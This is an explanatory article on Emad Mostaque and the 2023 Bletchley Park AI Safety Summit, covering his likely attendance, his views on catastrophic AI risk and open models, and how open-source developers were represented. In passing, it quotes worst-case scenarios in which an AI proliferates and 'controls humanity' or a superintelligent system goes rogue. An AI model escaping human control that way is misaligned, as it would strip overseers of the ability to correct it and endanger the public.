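# Emad Mostaque at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

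## What was the Bletchley summit, and what is known of Mostaque's part in it?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, brought together ministers from 28 countries, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Emad Mostaque was then chief executive of Stability AI, a London company famous for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company announced a few days before the summit that he would take part. There is good evidence that Stability AI was at the summit, but much weaker evidence that Mostaque was there in person.

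Sunak decided on the summit in the summer of 2023. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the event, explained the timing to MPs the week after it ended, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected OpenAI and its rivals to release models in 2024 backed by ten to a hundred times that investment. He told the committee that more investment tends to produce more capable models, but that even the developers cannot predict what a given model will be able to do. He added that models are by default available to a very broad range of people, some of whom might wish the country harm.

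The government's term for such systems was frontier AI. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a UK government briefing from September 2023, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that qualified in 2023 would therefore no longer qualify once better ones appeared. Officials also allowed for some narrow systems, meaning AI for a single task or a small set of tasks, if the capabilities were dangerous enough. Clifford recalled that the meaning of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue" before the process began.

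The government gave priority to misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, and to loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour might depart from human intentions. It accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation were also risks, but thought that existing international and domestic processes could deal with them best. It planned for only about 100 participants, partly because the venue is small. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, and Clifford wrote on X that the limit meant "making very tough decisions about invitations", as the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported.

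According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), day one opened with speeches, after which the delegates split into eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society, which included some of the wider harms. The other four discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The attending countries also agreed the Bletchley Declaration that day, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI. Day two was smaller and had a separate guest list.

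### Stability AI and open models

Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI with Cyrus Hodes in 2019. The company became well known in August 2022 when it released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures.

A model of this sort is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers adjust during training until the output is good. Stability AI made Stable Diffusion an open model by putting its weights on the internet, along with the code to run them. Anyone could download the file, run it on their own machine and train it further on, say, their own drawings. Ben Brooks, then Stability AI's head of public policy, also used "open" in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* for any model with publicly available parameters. People in 2023 often said "open source" instead, but not always with the same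 meaning. When Clifford explained that term to MPs, he included the code for training the model, which is a stricter standard.

With a closed model such as GPT-4, the developer keeps the weights. ChatGPT users send their questions to OpenAI's computers and get back only the answers, so OpenAI can refuse a request or withdraw the model altogether. Stability AI had some of that control over its own hosted services, where, as Brooks described, it filtered unsafe prompts and outputs. However, anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could run it without those services. The licence prohibited a range of unlawful and misleading uses, but the model would run just as well for someone who ignored it.

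By November 2023, developers had downloaded the company's models more than 100 million times, according to Brooks, and Stable Diffusion had generated up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images, according to Everypixel's statistics. Because of the "up to", the 80 percent figure is more useful as a sign of great popularity than as a measurement.

Despite its popularity, Stability AI was not obviously a frontier developer in the summit's sense, which required models that could perform a wide variety of tasks. Generating images falls well short of that. The company also had language models, some of which Brooks called highly capable, but much of his case to the senators was about the advantages of small open models, which may be hundreds of times smaller than GPT-4.

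### The evidence that Mostaque attended

Late in October, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* listed Stability AI as a likely guest, citing an earlier report by the news site Sifted. Stability AI then confirmed this, announcing that Mostaque and Brooks "will participate in the summit". The trade site BigDATAwire published the announcement on 27 October as *Stability AI Participating in the UK Government's AI Safety Summit* (2023). It included a statement from Mostaque, who wanted governments to support safety work well beyond the big corporate labs. This is the strongest document connecting Mostaque by name with the summit, but it shows only that he intended to go. The company was well placed to know his plans, though they could have changed in the five days before the summit.

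On 31 October the UK government updated its list of confirmed attendees, part of its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance. Stability AI is one of forty companies and related bodies on the list. The list includes only organisations, not individuals, so it does not show whether Stability AI sent Mostaque, Brooks or both. It was also incomplete. InstaDeep, an AI company not on the list, later reported that its chief executive, Karim Beguir, had represented the firm at Bletchley.

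The list names 120 governments, companies and other bodies, but the government had planned for around 100 people. That would leave less than one place for each organisation, and Stability AI had announced two people. Perhaps officials counted only the principal delegates and let advisers in as well, or perhaps they relaxed the limit as the event approached. If Stability AI did have just one place, Mostaque seems more likely than his colleague to have taken it, since Clifford planned to fill the company seats with chief executives. This is a guess based on the general plan, and no evidence specific to Stability AI supports it.

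After the event, Brooks included the UK summit in a written statement to the US Senate among the things in which "we participated". This is the best evidence that the company attended, because Brooks was describing a past event to legislators who could easily check the claim. But "we" means Stability AI, so the statement would be true even if Brooks had gone alone.

The public record of the discussions does not show what part Mostaque played in them. The day-one notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) name the chair of each roundtable and attribute nothing to anyone else. The government's press release for the first day, *Nations and AI experts convene for day one*, promised discussions with "key UK based developers" and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as examples. It did not mention Stability AI, which had its headquarters in London and called itself the country's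 leading generative AI firm. A Politico newsletter of 3 November, available through the industry body OpenUK (2023), placed Stability AI among the defenders of open models in the week's arguments but did not mention Mostaque. No known photograph, social media post or press report places Mostaque at Bletchley in person, and no known source indicates which roundtable he joined.

Some other participants' contributions are much better documented. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) records what she told government leaders and company executives at the summit, which she attended on both days as a civil society representative. There is no comparable record for Mostaque. He probably attended, because his company announced that he would, the company took part, and no report of a late withdrawal has surfaced. But this is an inference from the announcement, and it doesn't support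 any claim about what he said there.

### The second day's guest list

If Mostaque was at Bletchley, his part most likely ended after the first day. Clifford told the committee that the organisers had decided early on to make that day "broad and inclusive", with China fully involved. The second day ran on two tracks. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired what Clifford described as a "country-only" track for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. Sunak chaired the other, for a smaller set of governments that the organisers regarded as like-minded.

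Companies took part in the track led by Sunak. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that he would first meet senior representatives of governments and international bodies to discuss priorities for the next five years. Leading AI companies, academics and civil society would join a second session, mainly to discuss pre-deployment testing, in which governments help to check a model for dangerous capabilities before the developer releases it. Clifford said the group was smaller because this was "quite intrusive safety testing", the governments involved had long co-operated with one another on security, and the companies operated in their jurisdictions.

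Clifford told the MPs that "day two had a separate invite list", and that the government had invited nine developers. Seven were the companies he called the White House seven, the first to make voluntary safety commitments to the US government in 2023. The organisers added Mistral, a young French company, because it concentrated on open source, which they thought it was important to have represented. The ninth was Elon Musk's company, which Clifford called X, evidently meaning the AI developer xAI. All nine signed up to the testing plan. Stability AI had also made the White House commitments, but after the first seven, so it was not one of the companies Clifford meant by that name.

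The UK government's statement on the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), supports Clifford's account. Published on 2 November, it lists the industry participants as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Stability AI is not on the list. There are ten names, but Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and counting the two as one gives nine, the same total as Clifford's. Both accounts come from the organisers, so they are not independent of each other, but they agree on the companies, although one was published on the day of the session and the other was given as evidence to a parliamentary committee six days later.

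Stability AI may have been left out because it was not close enough to the frontier. When the committee's chair asked whether the list would grow, Clifford said he hoped it would include anyone working so near the frontier that the capabilities of their systems "are unknown at the time of training". A company whose main product was an image generator might well have fallen short of that test in 2023. This is an inference from Clifford's criterion, since his answer did not mention Stability AI. Releasing models openly cannot have been the reason for the exclusion, since Mistral was invited partly for doing so and Meta had recently built an open model too.

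The testing statement covers only governments and companies, so it leaves out some people who were at Bletchley on 2 November, such as Kak, who spoke that day. InstaDeep, which like Stability AI was not one of the nine companies, gave both dates for Beguir's attendance, though it may have been giving the dates of the summit. Mostaque may therefore have been at Bletchley that day too. But companies and governments made their agreement in the session on pre-deployment testing, and Clifford and the official statement both indicate that Stability AI did not take part in that session.

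## What did Mostaque say about the summit's focus on frontier risk?

Mostaque's only known comment on the summit came before it began. In the statement Stability AI issued on 27 October 2023, he said the company would encourage policymakers to support AI safety across the whole field, among "everyday researchers" as well as in corporate labs, and against both short-term risks and long-term threats.

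Mostaque's concerns were wider than the summit's scope. The organisers had confined the event to frontier AI, which only a few very well-funded companies could build, and had prioritised misuse and loss of control. Mostaque wanted governments to consider the many people working on AI outside those companies, and more immediate harms, as well. He still included the corporate labs and long-term threats, and he did not say that the government had picked the wrong subject.

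He also did not say whether "supporting" AI safety meant that governments should pay for research, give outsiders access to models, write rules or do something else. Most of the statement is about opportunity. He said that Britain could become an "AI superpower", that the benefits should reach everyone and "not just big tech", and that open technology was helping transparency and competition. As a chief executive about to be the government's guest, he had good reason to be polite, so the statement is weak evidence of what he thought of the agenda. His other remarks that year are more revealing, although none is about the summit.

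### What he had already said in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mostaque signed it, and Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that he was among the first 1,100 or so signatories, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

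The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), focused on the most capable general systems, much as the summit later did. Its signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. They called for new regulators, official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and a government moratorium if the labs would not pause on their own. So seven months before Bletchley, Mostaque had backed a plan that focused on the frontier and was far more drastic than the voluntary testing agreed there.

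He gave his reasons in WIRED's report on the letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. He said the people building these systems had called them a possible "existential threat to society and even humanity" and had no plan that would fully deal with the danger. He wanted the industry to put commercial priorities aside for a while. Signing required little sacrifice from Stability AI at the time, because it had no model near GPT-4's level, but the pause might have limited him later. He recalled in late 2024 that he had spent much of 2023 wondering whether the company should compete with OpenAI and DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

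He went further in a BBC interview in May, *AI creator on the risks, opportunities*. *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario* (Mollman, 2023) quoted the main passages. Asked for the worst case, Mostaque said that AI "proliferates and basically it controls humanity", since there could be a million copies of such a system. He did not expect this, and guessed that a more capable AI would find people a bit boring and leave, like the one in the film *Her*. But he added that he could be wrong and that the question deserved public discussion. In another interview that month, he said that when the makers of the models give such warnings, "we should probably have an open discussion about that" (Newsio, *Artificial intelligence will get crazier and crazier without controls*, 2023).

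He also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists him as CEO of Stability AI. The statement is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it did not commit anyone to slowing down, and several leading figures at the frontier companies signed it too, including OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

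In the same month, Mostaque sent the US Senate a paper in favour of open models. Stability AI announced it in *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, where he argued that the public must be able to scrutinise technology on which the economy will depend. He said open models and open datasets would improve safety through transparency, help competition and keep the United States ahead in critical AI capabilities. The October statement made much the same case for Britain, and both documents praised "grassroots innovation".

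Mostaque took catastrophic risk seriously, unlike those who thought it a distraction. He had endorsed both of the year's best-known warnings about it and described a catastrophic scenario of his own on the BBC. Unlike many others who were worried, he regarded openness as part of the remedy. He told the BBC that there should be no need to trust developers, because outsiders can criticise a company that builds its models in the open.

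Mostaque did not resolve a tension in his position in 2023. If the worst case is a dangerous system that multiplies out of control, letting anyone download the weights seems an odd precaution. Transparency helps people find a model's faults, but it does not by itself stop someone from running it. His position makes more sense if he thought the models then being released were far from dangerous, or that secrecy would fail anyway. He made the second argument soon after the summit.

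### The conversation with Peter Diamandis

Mostaque is not known to have commented on the summit in any interview, broadcast or post on X while it was under way. The closest record in time is a conversation about AI governance with Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, nearly three weeks later. The podcast listing, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?* (2023), dates it to 22 November. They spoke during the crisis at OpenAI, whose board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

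Mostaque's remarks are known mainly from a third-party summary that Ray Data Co published under the episode's title, *Who Will Governthe Future of AGI?*. According to this summary, he argued that talk of existential risk from AGI had "hijacked" the safety debate. In his view, thinking about extinction leads people to adopt the precautionary principle, the idea that one should hold back until a thing is shown to be safe, and therefore to favour central authority. He thought this was the wrong result, and he wanted to treat governance, meaning who controls the technology, separately from safety.

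As an alternative, Mostaque proposed that regulators set standards for training data, much as they do for food ingredients. He reasoned that a model trained on good data with nothing in it about anthrax would not give out instructions for making anthrax. He also wanted countries to own their models instead of depending on foreign ones they could not inspect. He thought containment was impossible and claimed that China and Russia already had GPT-4's weights. According to the summary, he gave no evidence for this.

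It would be wrong to present these remarks as criticism of Bletchley. The obvious occasion for them was the trouble at OpenAI. Neither the summary nor the podcast listing mentions the summit, and there appears to be no published transcript, so it is unclear whether Bletchley came up in the 54-minute talk. The word "hijacked" may also be the summariser's.

The general point fits what Mostaque said later. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, a podcast interview from late 2024, he recalled signing the pause letter because there was too little discussion, and added that "maybe we move too far towards AI doomerism". His complaint in November 2023 was therefore about the effect of fear on policy. He could make it without thinking the fear was baseless, so it does not contradict his signature on the two statements.

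In the 2024 interview, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out a weakness in the anthrax argument. Models generalise, so a capable one might work out some of what its developers left out. Mostaque replied that cleaner data would at least make a model less likely to go wrong at the start, but conceded that this might change once a model could act on its own and browse the internet. As Clifford explained to MPs, people can also train a finished model further on a specialised subject, such as biology. With an open model, anyone who has the weights could put back what the developer had removed. Data standards would probably reduce accidents and casual misuse, but they would do less against a determined expert.

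### Does a focus on the frontier favour large companies?

Mostaque's worry about central control was one form of a wider criticism of the summit, that attention to extreme future risks suits the biggest AI companies. If the danger lies in the most advanced models, governments need help from the few companies that understand them, which gives those companies a say in the rules. Large companies can also bear rules with high fixed costs more easily than small companies can. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage in this way.

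Michael Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, reported that many in civil society saw the narrow scope as "a co-optation of AI safety by powerful corporate interests". Peta Masters, a researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that the leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists and overclaiming. Others objected more to what the agenda gave little attention to than to the companies' influence. In a London speech on the first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described an elderly man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him.

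The opposing argument is that a frontier focus puts the burden on the companies best able to carry it. Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and by then head of Inflection AI, advised "focus on the big guys" in City A.M.'s *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit*. Inflection was one of the companies that agreed to pre-deployment testing, so he was recommending scrutiny of his own business, although an established company may also welcome rules that its future rivals will have to meet. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the summit, argued more broadly that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that some challengers to the largest companies also wanted government to step in.

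Suleyman's side has the stronger argument about immediate burdens. The testing agreement imposed nothing on Stability AI, and it was voluntary even for the nine developers that joined. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". The capture argument is more convincing about the longer run. Clifford hoped the testing would eventually produce common standards for calling a model safe, and smaller developers might one day have to meet standards that the large ones had helped to develop.

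The government had taken some precautions against this. It was setting up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate models, with £100 million for that financial year and the next. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, said one reason was to avoid companies "marking their own homework". Mostaque would not have been alone if he raised the concentration of power at Bletchley. Clifford said it came up a lot there, because so few companies could afford to train the largest models and nearly all of them were in the United States, London or China.

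Clifford and Mian also answered the complaint that present-day harms were being neglected. Clifford said he personally rejected "the long-term/short-term dichotomy", since much more powerful models might arrive within a year. He counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk. He said the institute's researchers had demonstrated at one of the roundtables that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian thought the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". He said companies also worked on bias and transparency.

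This reply is partly fair. One of the roundtables did deal with harms to society, and calling a risk long-term is a poor reason to ignore it if the technology is moving fast. But the two men were defending their own event, and the government's September briefing had said that bias and misinformation were best addressed through other processes. Clifford acknowledged that the summit concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about whether discrimination and unequal economic effects count as safety issues.

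Mostaque and the organisers were close on this point, since he had asked for both kinds of risk to get attention and they said both had. Their answer was much less relevant to the other half of his sentence, about "everyday researchers". Extending the agenda from biological weapons to bias does not help a researcher who wants to study a model but cannot get access to it.

Mostaque had a commercial interest in how AI was regulated. Stability AI's business rested on open models, and in May, according to Mollman, it was trying to raise money at a valuation of $4 billion. Strict controls on releasing weights would have hurt it far more than OpenAI. Regulating training data suited it too. By Mostaque's own account, outsiders could look through the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion and find objectionable material in it, so a transparency rule would have required more change from rivals with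 secret data. But openness about data also carried legal risk for Stability AI, which Getty Images was suing over the pictures it had trained on.

Mostaque had a stake in the issue, but he could still be right, and the closed developers had interests too. A better test is whether he changed his mind after he stopped running Stability AI.

### His views since leaving Stability AI

Mostaque stepped down in March 2024, while the company had financial and leadership trouble. NYU's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’* quotes the different reason he gave in its title. He then founded Intelligent Internet, which builds open AI systems for uses such as health, education and government. So he still had a commercial interest in supporting openness, but his warnings about catastrophe became much stronger.

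By late 2024 Mostaque put the chance that AI would doom humanity at 50 percent, with no time limit. He told Labenz that the odds might be even worse without AI, because people were not holding things together well on their own. He seems to have arrived at the 50 percent figure after the summit, because when a later interviewer asked how long he had held it, he said a couple of years and connected it with his decision to leave Stability AI.

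He had also given up on a pause. In the 2024 interview, he said that the largest companies in the world were now AI companies and that no government could let itself fall behind. He thought that making developers liable for harm would fail for the same reason. He still wanted a simple rule requiring anyone who used AI to make decisions in a regulated industry to disclose the data behind it. He accepted in principle the idea that the summit's testing plan depended on, allowing that regulation and controlled access might have a place for "the most capable models out there", though he expected this to be very difficult.

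Despite his support for openness, Mostaque said that his team had withheld an advanced speech model it had built, because a convincing copy of a loved one's voice could be used to manipulate people. He wanted heavy regulation of such systems. He was also less worried about a runaway system at one of the big labs than about decentralised ones, which he thought could develop very quickly. Both views suggest that he did not simply want fewer rules for companies like his own.

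In 2025 Mostaque turned to economics. His book *The Last Economy* is about what happens when machines can do most paid work, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs* he told Labenz that he did not "really care about general intelligence". He expected the real disruption to come from AI that merely follows instructions well and is cheap enough to run almost anywhere. This continues the wider view of risk in the October 2023 statement. A policy aimed only at the most advanced models would miss much of the harm he had in mind.

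He made the whole argument again in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show on AI catastrophe. According to Shapira's transcript, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, he still put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. He thought superintelligence would need no more computing power than already existed, so halting data centre construction would no longer be enough. He also repeated his old objection to central control, saying that "no one is trustworthy enough to have control over this technology".

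As a counterweight, Mostaque proposed open AI systems that advise governments and a personal AI for every citizen that works for its owner instead of a company. Shapira objected that a superintelligent system could go rogue however democratic the network around it was. Mostaque granted that even his own system might. He argued that transparency made this less likely, but found it hard to see the risk falling below 30 or 40 percent even if everyone adopted his plan.

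The clearest change since 2023 is in what he expects from governments. He had signed a letter asking them to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop, and had then urged them to support all kinds of safety work. In 2026 he told Shapira that regulation would not stop the most dangerous systems. He agreed that an international treaty allowing for a pause would be valuable, but said it was "probably too late" because every country knew what was at stake and none would hold back. By July he was discussing AI governance on another podcast, in an episode called *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it* (2026). The title may be the host's wording, but Mostaque had raised the same worry with the BBC six months before Bletchley, when he asked what democracy would mean once something more capable than people existed.

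## Were open-source developers represented?

Companies that released open models had a fair number of places at Bletchley on day one, and some joined the smaller meeting on day two. Independent and volunteer developers had almost nobody representing them. Much of the criticism of the guest list did not distinguish between these two groups, and some of it was about start-ups or trade unions instead.

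### Counting the official list

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees includes forty industry and related organisations. At least nine were open-source developers under a fairly generous definition, which counts any organisation that released an open language or image model in 2023, before the summit, or that hosted open models for others.

| Organisation | Open release in 2023 | Main activity open release or hosting? |
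|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion XL | Yes |
| Hugging Face | StarCoder, with partners; also hosts other developers' models | Yes |
| EleutherAI | Pythia | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 2 | No |
| Databricks | Dolly 2.0 | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen-7B | No |
| Salesforce | XGen-7B | No |
| Adept | Persimmon-8B | No |

Nine out of forty, a little under a quarter, is a minimum, because other companies on the list also occasionally released weights. Microsoft, for example, published a small research model called phi-1.5 in September 2023. Without a starting date, the count would also include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because it released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and would be too broad to be of much use.

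The total falls to four if open models have to be the organisation's main activity, and to three if it also has to be a business, since EleutherAI is a non-profit research group. This narrower count is probably a better guide to who would have defended open release at a roundtable. If governments had restricted publishing weights, Salesforce, unlike Stability AI, could have kept selling software much as before. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, is an exception because its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was one of the best-known defenders of open models. The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023) named him among those attending.

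A purist would count by licence instead. OpenUK's *written evidence (LLM0115)* (2024) to a House of Lords inquiry argued that Llama 2 was not open source, because its licence has commercial restrictions and the standard definition lets anyone use the software for any purpose. OpenUK had partnered with Meta on the model's release, so it had no obvious motive to be harsh. Its test would seem to exclude Stable Diffusion too, since that licence also rules out some uses. Yet OpenUK had itself used the term more loosely in July 2023, when it placed Stability AI among the top five open-source AI repositories in the UK.

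Two more organisations involved in open AI appear on the list under academia and civil society. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, had released the Falcon language models, which OpenUK accepted as true open source. Including it would bring the total to ten. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigned for open AI more than it developed models.

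### The smaller meeting on day two

Of the nine companies in the session on pre-deployment testing, at least Meta, Mistral and Microsoft had released open models that year. Microsoft's was a small research model, and only Mistral concentrated on open models.

Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Mistral had raised a lot of capital, but that the crucial point was its focus on open source, "so it was an important voice to have at the table". This is the clearest evidence that the organisers treated open-source developers as needing representation. They also seem to have relaxed their usual standard to include Mistral. Its only public model was far smaller than GPT-4, and it seems unlikely that the company would have been invited on capability alone.

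Clifford did not say why they chose Mistral over Stability AI. But he described the nine as among the most prominent creators of large language models, and Stability AI was better known for its image generators.

A single young company, Mistral, gave open-source developers limited representation. It could tell the governments how testing would affect a business with investors and a legal department, but it was less able to speak for a student who downloads a model and retrains it at home.

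### Developers without a company

People like that student do a good deal of the work on open models. OpenUK told the Lords that after Meta's first Llama model leaked in the spring of 2023, volunteers and small teams improved on it faster than anyone had seen in AI. It cited a leaked memo in which a Google employee warned that the big companies had no lasting advantage over these developers, though OpenUK acknowledged that this was one employee's opinion.

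Open-source developers' interests can also differ from those of the companies that supply the models. OpenUK argued that a company that attaches commercial conditions to its model may gain long-term control over everything others build on it, and so has an interest in keeping the meaning of "open" vague. If that is right, Meta's attendance at Bletchley did not mean that the people who use Llama were represented.

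Open-source developers had very little representation on the official list. EleutherAI comes closest, since it began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, but by the summit it had become a formal institute with Stability AI among its funders. The list does not include the bodies that usually speak for open-source programmers: the Linux Foundation, the Open Source Initiative (which maintains the standard definition of open source) and OpenUK. It also omits LAION, the volunteer organisation that assembled the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion. OpenUK had picked out five British repositories in July, but only two belonged to organisations on the list, Stability AI and Google DeepMind. The other three belonged to MindsDB, Unify.ai and Significant Gravitas, which makes the popular AutoGPT program.

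It is not obvious who could have represented open-source developers. Volunteers have no elected leader, and no delegate could have made promises on their behalf. *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* (Woollacott, 2023) quotes Joseph Thacker, a security researcher who thought that open-source developers were close to matching companies at the frontier and that "developers in their basement" would not be fully transparent with governments. An organiser might take this as a reason to deal only with companies, which can sign an agreement. But if open-source developers were as close to the frontier as Thacker thought, that was also a reason to hear from people who knew how they work.

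### The complaints

After the countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, called for the open-source software and open-data business communities to be included. She told Woollacott that their input would help to shape the transparency the Declaration asked for. Two weeks later, OpenUK told the Lords in evidence that discussions had included a few companies with open-source products, but not representatives of the open-source community. It wanted government to engage with the foundations and representative bodies. OpenUK was describing policy discussions in general, not only the summit, and is itself one of the bodies that would have gained a seat. Still, the summit's attendee list supports both parts of its claim about who was included.

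*5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023) reported that Brock praised the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, who had spoken up for open source that week. The phrase "left out in the cold" comes from a heading in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, not from Brock. ITPro's point was mainly that her argument for openness had not won at the summit, not that nobody was there to make it.

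Victor Botev, chief technology officer of the Oslo start-up Iris.ai, also mentioned open-source developers specifically. He told The Next Web that they and smaller AI firms often pioneer new ideas, "yet their voices on regulation go unheard". He also said the summit's 100 guests were primarily world leaders and big technology companies. The list contradicts most of this. It includes at least nine organisations with recent open models, and 46 of its 120 entries are universities, charities and other academic or civil society bodies. Botev's figure of 100 was the planned attendance, and the UK government later said about 150 people attended. He may not have seen the final list, which the government updated the day before the article came out. He was right about independent developers, and about the prominence of big companies on day two.

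In the same article Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, objected to the "shutting out of many in the AI startup community". She did not mention open source, and as an investor in start-ups she had an interest in seeing more of them invited. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the forty industry organisations, 18 of them large established firms and 16 start-ups or scale-ups (start-ups that have begun to grow quickly). Many start-ups were shut out, as Almasque said, but the summit did not exclude them as a class. UKTN also found that the 16 leaned towards older and larger firms, such as Faculty AI, founded in 2014, and that half of the forty organisations had their headquarters in the United States.

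The most widely supported protest, an open letter to Sunak signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals, had little to do with open models. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and Open Rights Group co-ordinated the letter and published it on 30 October. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out its main charge, that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", such as people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm. The letter also warned that a handful of big companies were capturing power at the expense of small businesses and artists, but it did not mention open-source developers, so signing it did not imply support for Brock's complaint.

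Two of those signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the official list. This is consistent with the letter, which had called civil society's involvement "selective and limited". Several invited groups made a similar criticism in a joint statement during the summit. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they wanted a wider range of voices, particularly from outside the richer countries, and warned against treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on risk. The criticism is harder to dismiss as resentment at being left out because the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both on the government's list, signed the joint statement.

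### The organisers' defence

The organisers had answered some of this in advance. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported that Clifford attributed the limit to the small venue and the aim of a tightly focused meeting, with company places only for those "building the most powerful models". He denied that the aim was to "pull up the drawbridge" and said the companies would be there so that governments could properly scrutinise firms whose systems might have dangerous capabilities. As the event opened, Donelan similarly said that it would gather "the right people with the right expertise", in a government press release reprinted by the local news site NEN.

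On this view, companies were invited more to answer for their work than to be rewarded for it. That is a good reason to invite OpenAI rather than a small medical start-up. It also fits day two, which centred on a testing agreement that only developers of powerful models could carry out.

The focus on powerful models explains the day-one guest list less well, because the final list did not follow that rule. Arm designs chips, Darktrace sells cybersecurity and Helsing makes defence technology, and none of them was known for building the most powerful general models. techUK, a trade association, builds no models. The organisers evidently made room for other kinds of expertise, which was sensible, but the focus on powerful models therefore cannot by itself explain why techUK had a place and OpenUK did not. The size of the venue is a better explanation, since any list of that length would have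 left out someone with a good case.

Officials could also point to events outside the summit. Mian told the Commons committee that the government had held events and discussions beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. The AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, was meant to include a broader range of voices and cover more than frontier safety. These events gave more people a chance to be heard, but not at the ministers' meetings with the companies.

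### Did Mostaque complain?

Mostaque is not known to have criticised the guest list. His call for governments to support "everyday researchers" came closest, but it was about who should get help with AI safety, not who should have been at Bletchley. The Next Web described him as one of the summit's "high-profile supporters" in the same article that carried Botev's and Almasque's objections.

Mostaque was not prominent in the open-source campaign that week. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* defended open models but did not mention the summit's guest list. Its signatories included Amba Kak of AI Now and people from EleutherAI, Mistral, Hugging Face and Meta. Mostaque is not among the first 82 signatories Mozilla names, though he could be among the other 1,700 or so.

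## How did the summit treat open models?

The governments at Bletchley took no joint position on open models and left the subject out of the Bletchley Declaration. The British officials who wrote up the discussions recorded points on both sides and deferred the question to later summits. Their write-ups lean slightly towards caution, but two senior politicians, one Chinese and one British, were much more favourable to openness.

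### The official texts

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not use the terms "open source", "open access" or "weights". Its closest wording is a promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions, which is about diplomacy. The countries agreed that anyone developing "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems has a particularly strong responsibility for their safety, and they encouraged everyone involved to explain how they would measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. Both statements apply to open and closed developers alike. But a developer that has published its weights can do very little monitoring, and the countries did not say whether that counts against publishing.

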